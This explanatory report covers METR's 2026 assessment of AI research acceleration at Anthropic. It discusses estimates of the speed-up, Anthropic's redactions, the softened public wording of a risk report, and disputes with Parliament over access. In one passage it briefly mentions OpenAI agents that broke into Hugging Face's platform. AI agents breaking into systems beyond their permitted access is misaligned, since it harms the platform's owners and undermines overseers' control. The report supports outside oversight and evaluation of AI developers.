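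The ratio is sensitive to the earlier rate. If the true earlier rate in this example had been 13.5 points a year, the same 19 points would give an acceleration of only about 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to these tests less than other companies do.

Overall, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate has doubled, that guess implies that AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier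 level.

The published evidence included informal polls in which employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life" to METR.

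METR had stronger evidence but could not publish it. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. That right was much broader than the categories Anthropic announced on 15 October, perhaps because the work had begun two months earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

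METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

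| METR publication | What the company removed | Stated ground | Effect on METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Short passages on data, training, differences between models and internal research | Misuse and commercial sensitivity | Material for the size of the step to Opus 4 and from Opus 4 to 4.1 |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Five passages | Intellectual property (four) and public safety (one) | No large influence |
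| Review of the R&D section, May 2026 | No specific redactions to assess | None | METR relied on unpublished evidence |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Nothing important beyond what the report notes | Varies | None beyond what the report notes |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | It could accelerate other developers | Large |

The redacted evidence apparently did not settle the rate itself, since METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is no narrower than the range from the test scores alone. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put them together. The redactions probably hindered readers more in judging how much of the acceleration comes from AI and whether anything is likely to slow it down, because on those points METR's judgement was most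 subjective or Anthropic removed the details.

Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so there were no findings to redact. METR could still report the cancellation.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so it could compare that version with the public one.

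In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company did not believe its work was moving twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

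The public sentence accurately described the central estimate, but it made a near tie sound like a clear result. If the indicator had a standard error of 0.2, which would be modest for this kind of measurement, a best estimate of 1.97 would leave about a 44% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would lower that chance, but hardly enough for a reader to ignore it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

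The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when its models are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic had just written in documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed it.

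METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

The private wording seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. A rival that learned in August that Anthropic might have passed a factor of two would not have learned how to do the same. It might have felt more pressure to hurry, but Anthropic was already saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster. Confidentiality kept this doubt from the public for nearly three months, while people outside the company were arguing about whether AI development should slow down.

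### The letters from Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report and the basis for Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

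Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic had objected that publication would help other developers. That is a much weaker reason to refuse his second request, because MPs who read a report in confidence do not publish it. White's letter had not discussed letting MPs read a report in confidence.

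Anthropic could still argue that sharing secrets with a parliamentary committee is risky. Committees normally publish their evidence, and a company has little recourse if MPs decide that the public should see a document. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained and published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. MPs might also need experts to explain tables of training metrics, and each expert would be another person who could leak them. Anthropic could meet most of these concerns by letting MPs and an adviser read the report in a supervised room without taking copies.

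In the letter, White also reminded the committee that Amodei wanted legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. To set such a limit, legislators would need to know how fast a company's systems are improving, how to measure that and what might slow it down. Anthropic had redacted many of the measurements, forecasts and details of bottlenecks that would help them.

Congress could go further, because it can compel a company to hand over documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not have been released otherwise. That is a fair reply to anyone who compares the assessment with an ideal one, because without METR's access, outsiders would have had only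 public models to go on. Mowshowitz thinks those alone could support the view that progress had sped up only once, with the release of Claude Mythos.

### Whether disclosure would help other developers

Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, defended the redactions in a post that the Associated Press reported. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

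This is more plausible for some of the redacted evidence than for the rest. A rival that knew which stage of training was holding Anthropic back could assign its own staff to that stage early, or avoid a method that had disappointed Anthropic. A rival that saw only an estimate of how much the algorithms had improved would learn that better methods existed, but not how they worked. Yet Anthropic published Kaplan's upper limit on the compute behind most of its 2026 models the same day White refused the committee's first request. The company was evidently willing to disclose some secrets on this subject, though outsiders can't tell how close Kaplan's disclosures come to the redacted estimates.

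As with OpenAI's GPT-4 report, outsiders can't separate the commercial motive from the safety one. Amodei has argued publicly that AI is advancing too fast, so he may sincerely want to keep rivals from speeding up. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and the company had a stock market listing ahead. Byrne took White's reasoning as a sign that companies were putting competition before public safety. That may be unfair to Anthropic's motives, but White put commercial sensitivity first in the letter and did not estimate how much disclosure would speed anyone up.

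The most developed argument for publishing the evidence came from within METR, six weeks before the assessment. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the world will need common technical standards to prevent people from losing control of AI, but that nobody yet knows enough to write them. She considers companies' safety claims too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, so she wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, producing evidence and publishing it.

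She expects three benefits. Companies would learn in detail how their competitors handle problems such as monitoring, which they find legally and socially hard to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could join the argument. Readers could also judge the evaluators, because a careless or overly friendly evaluator looks much like a good one if it publishes only a verdict.

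The first benefit conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because it requires competitors to learn from what an evaluator publishes. Whether that is good depends on what they learn. Most people would be pleased if OpenAI copied a better way of monitoring its agents from a report on Anthropic, but Cotra herself might not be if it copied a way to automate research sooner. The November assessment was about the speed of research, where evidence of acceleration is especially likely to contain hints about how to achieve it. It was therefore a hard case for her argument and a poor guide to how much a company should redact from a report on its safeguards.

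Her other two reasons do not depend on competitors copying anything. Several outside scientists could read the evidence under a duty of confidence and say publicly whether they agreed with METR. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

Cotra accepts that investigators will have to work around redactions of intellectual property and will never publish everything. METR's own investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face left out its prompts and code, but she thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment can't do that, since most of the best evidence is missing.

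### METR's independence

Readers cannot see the evidence, so they have to judge the estimate by the credibility of the people who made it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing one company's goodwill would not force it to close.

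Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody asks it to. Anthropic chose METR, could decline its requests and cancelled one of its planned checks. Experts who spoke to Reuters feared that, without agreed standards and laws, companies could dictate how evaluators examine their models.

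People also move between evaluators and developers. One member of the METR team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The disclosure is reassuring in this case, but the field is small, and Anthropic would often like to hire the evaluators best qualified to judge its research.

METR's record is fairly good evidence that it will contradict the company hosting it. It said in May that Anthropic's published evidence did not support the company's conclusion, and in November that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold in July. It also complained about the redactions in the same document that Anthropic had redacted. A sceptic could equally suspect METR of a bias towards finding danger, because donors fund it to study dangers from AI and a finding of rapid acceleration makes that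 work look more urgent. The redactions make that suspicion hard to answer too.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. METR did not publish enough for anyone to repeat the November assessment, but a second evaluator could repeat it if Anthropic provided the same records. Anthropic says it is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. If two teams read the same evidence separately and reached similar estimates, readers would have more reason to believe the result, and rivals would learn almost nothing new. Both teams would still depend on the records Anthropic chose to show them.
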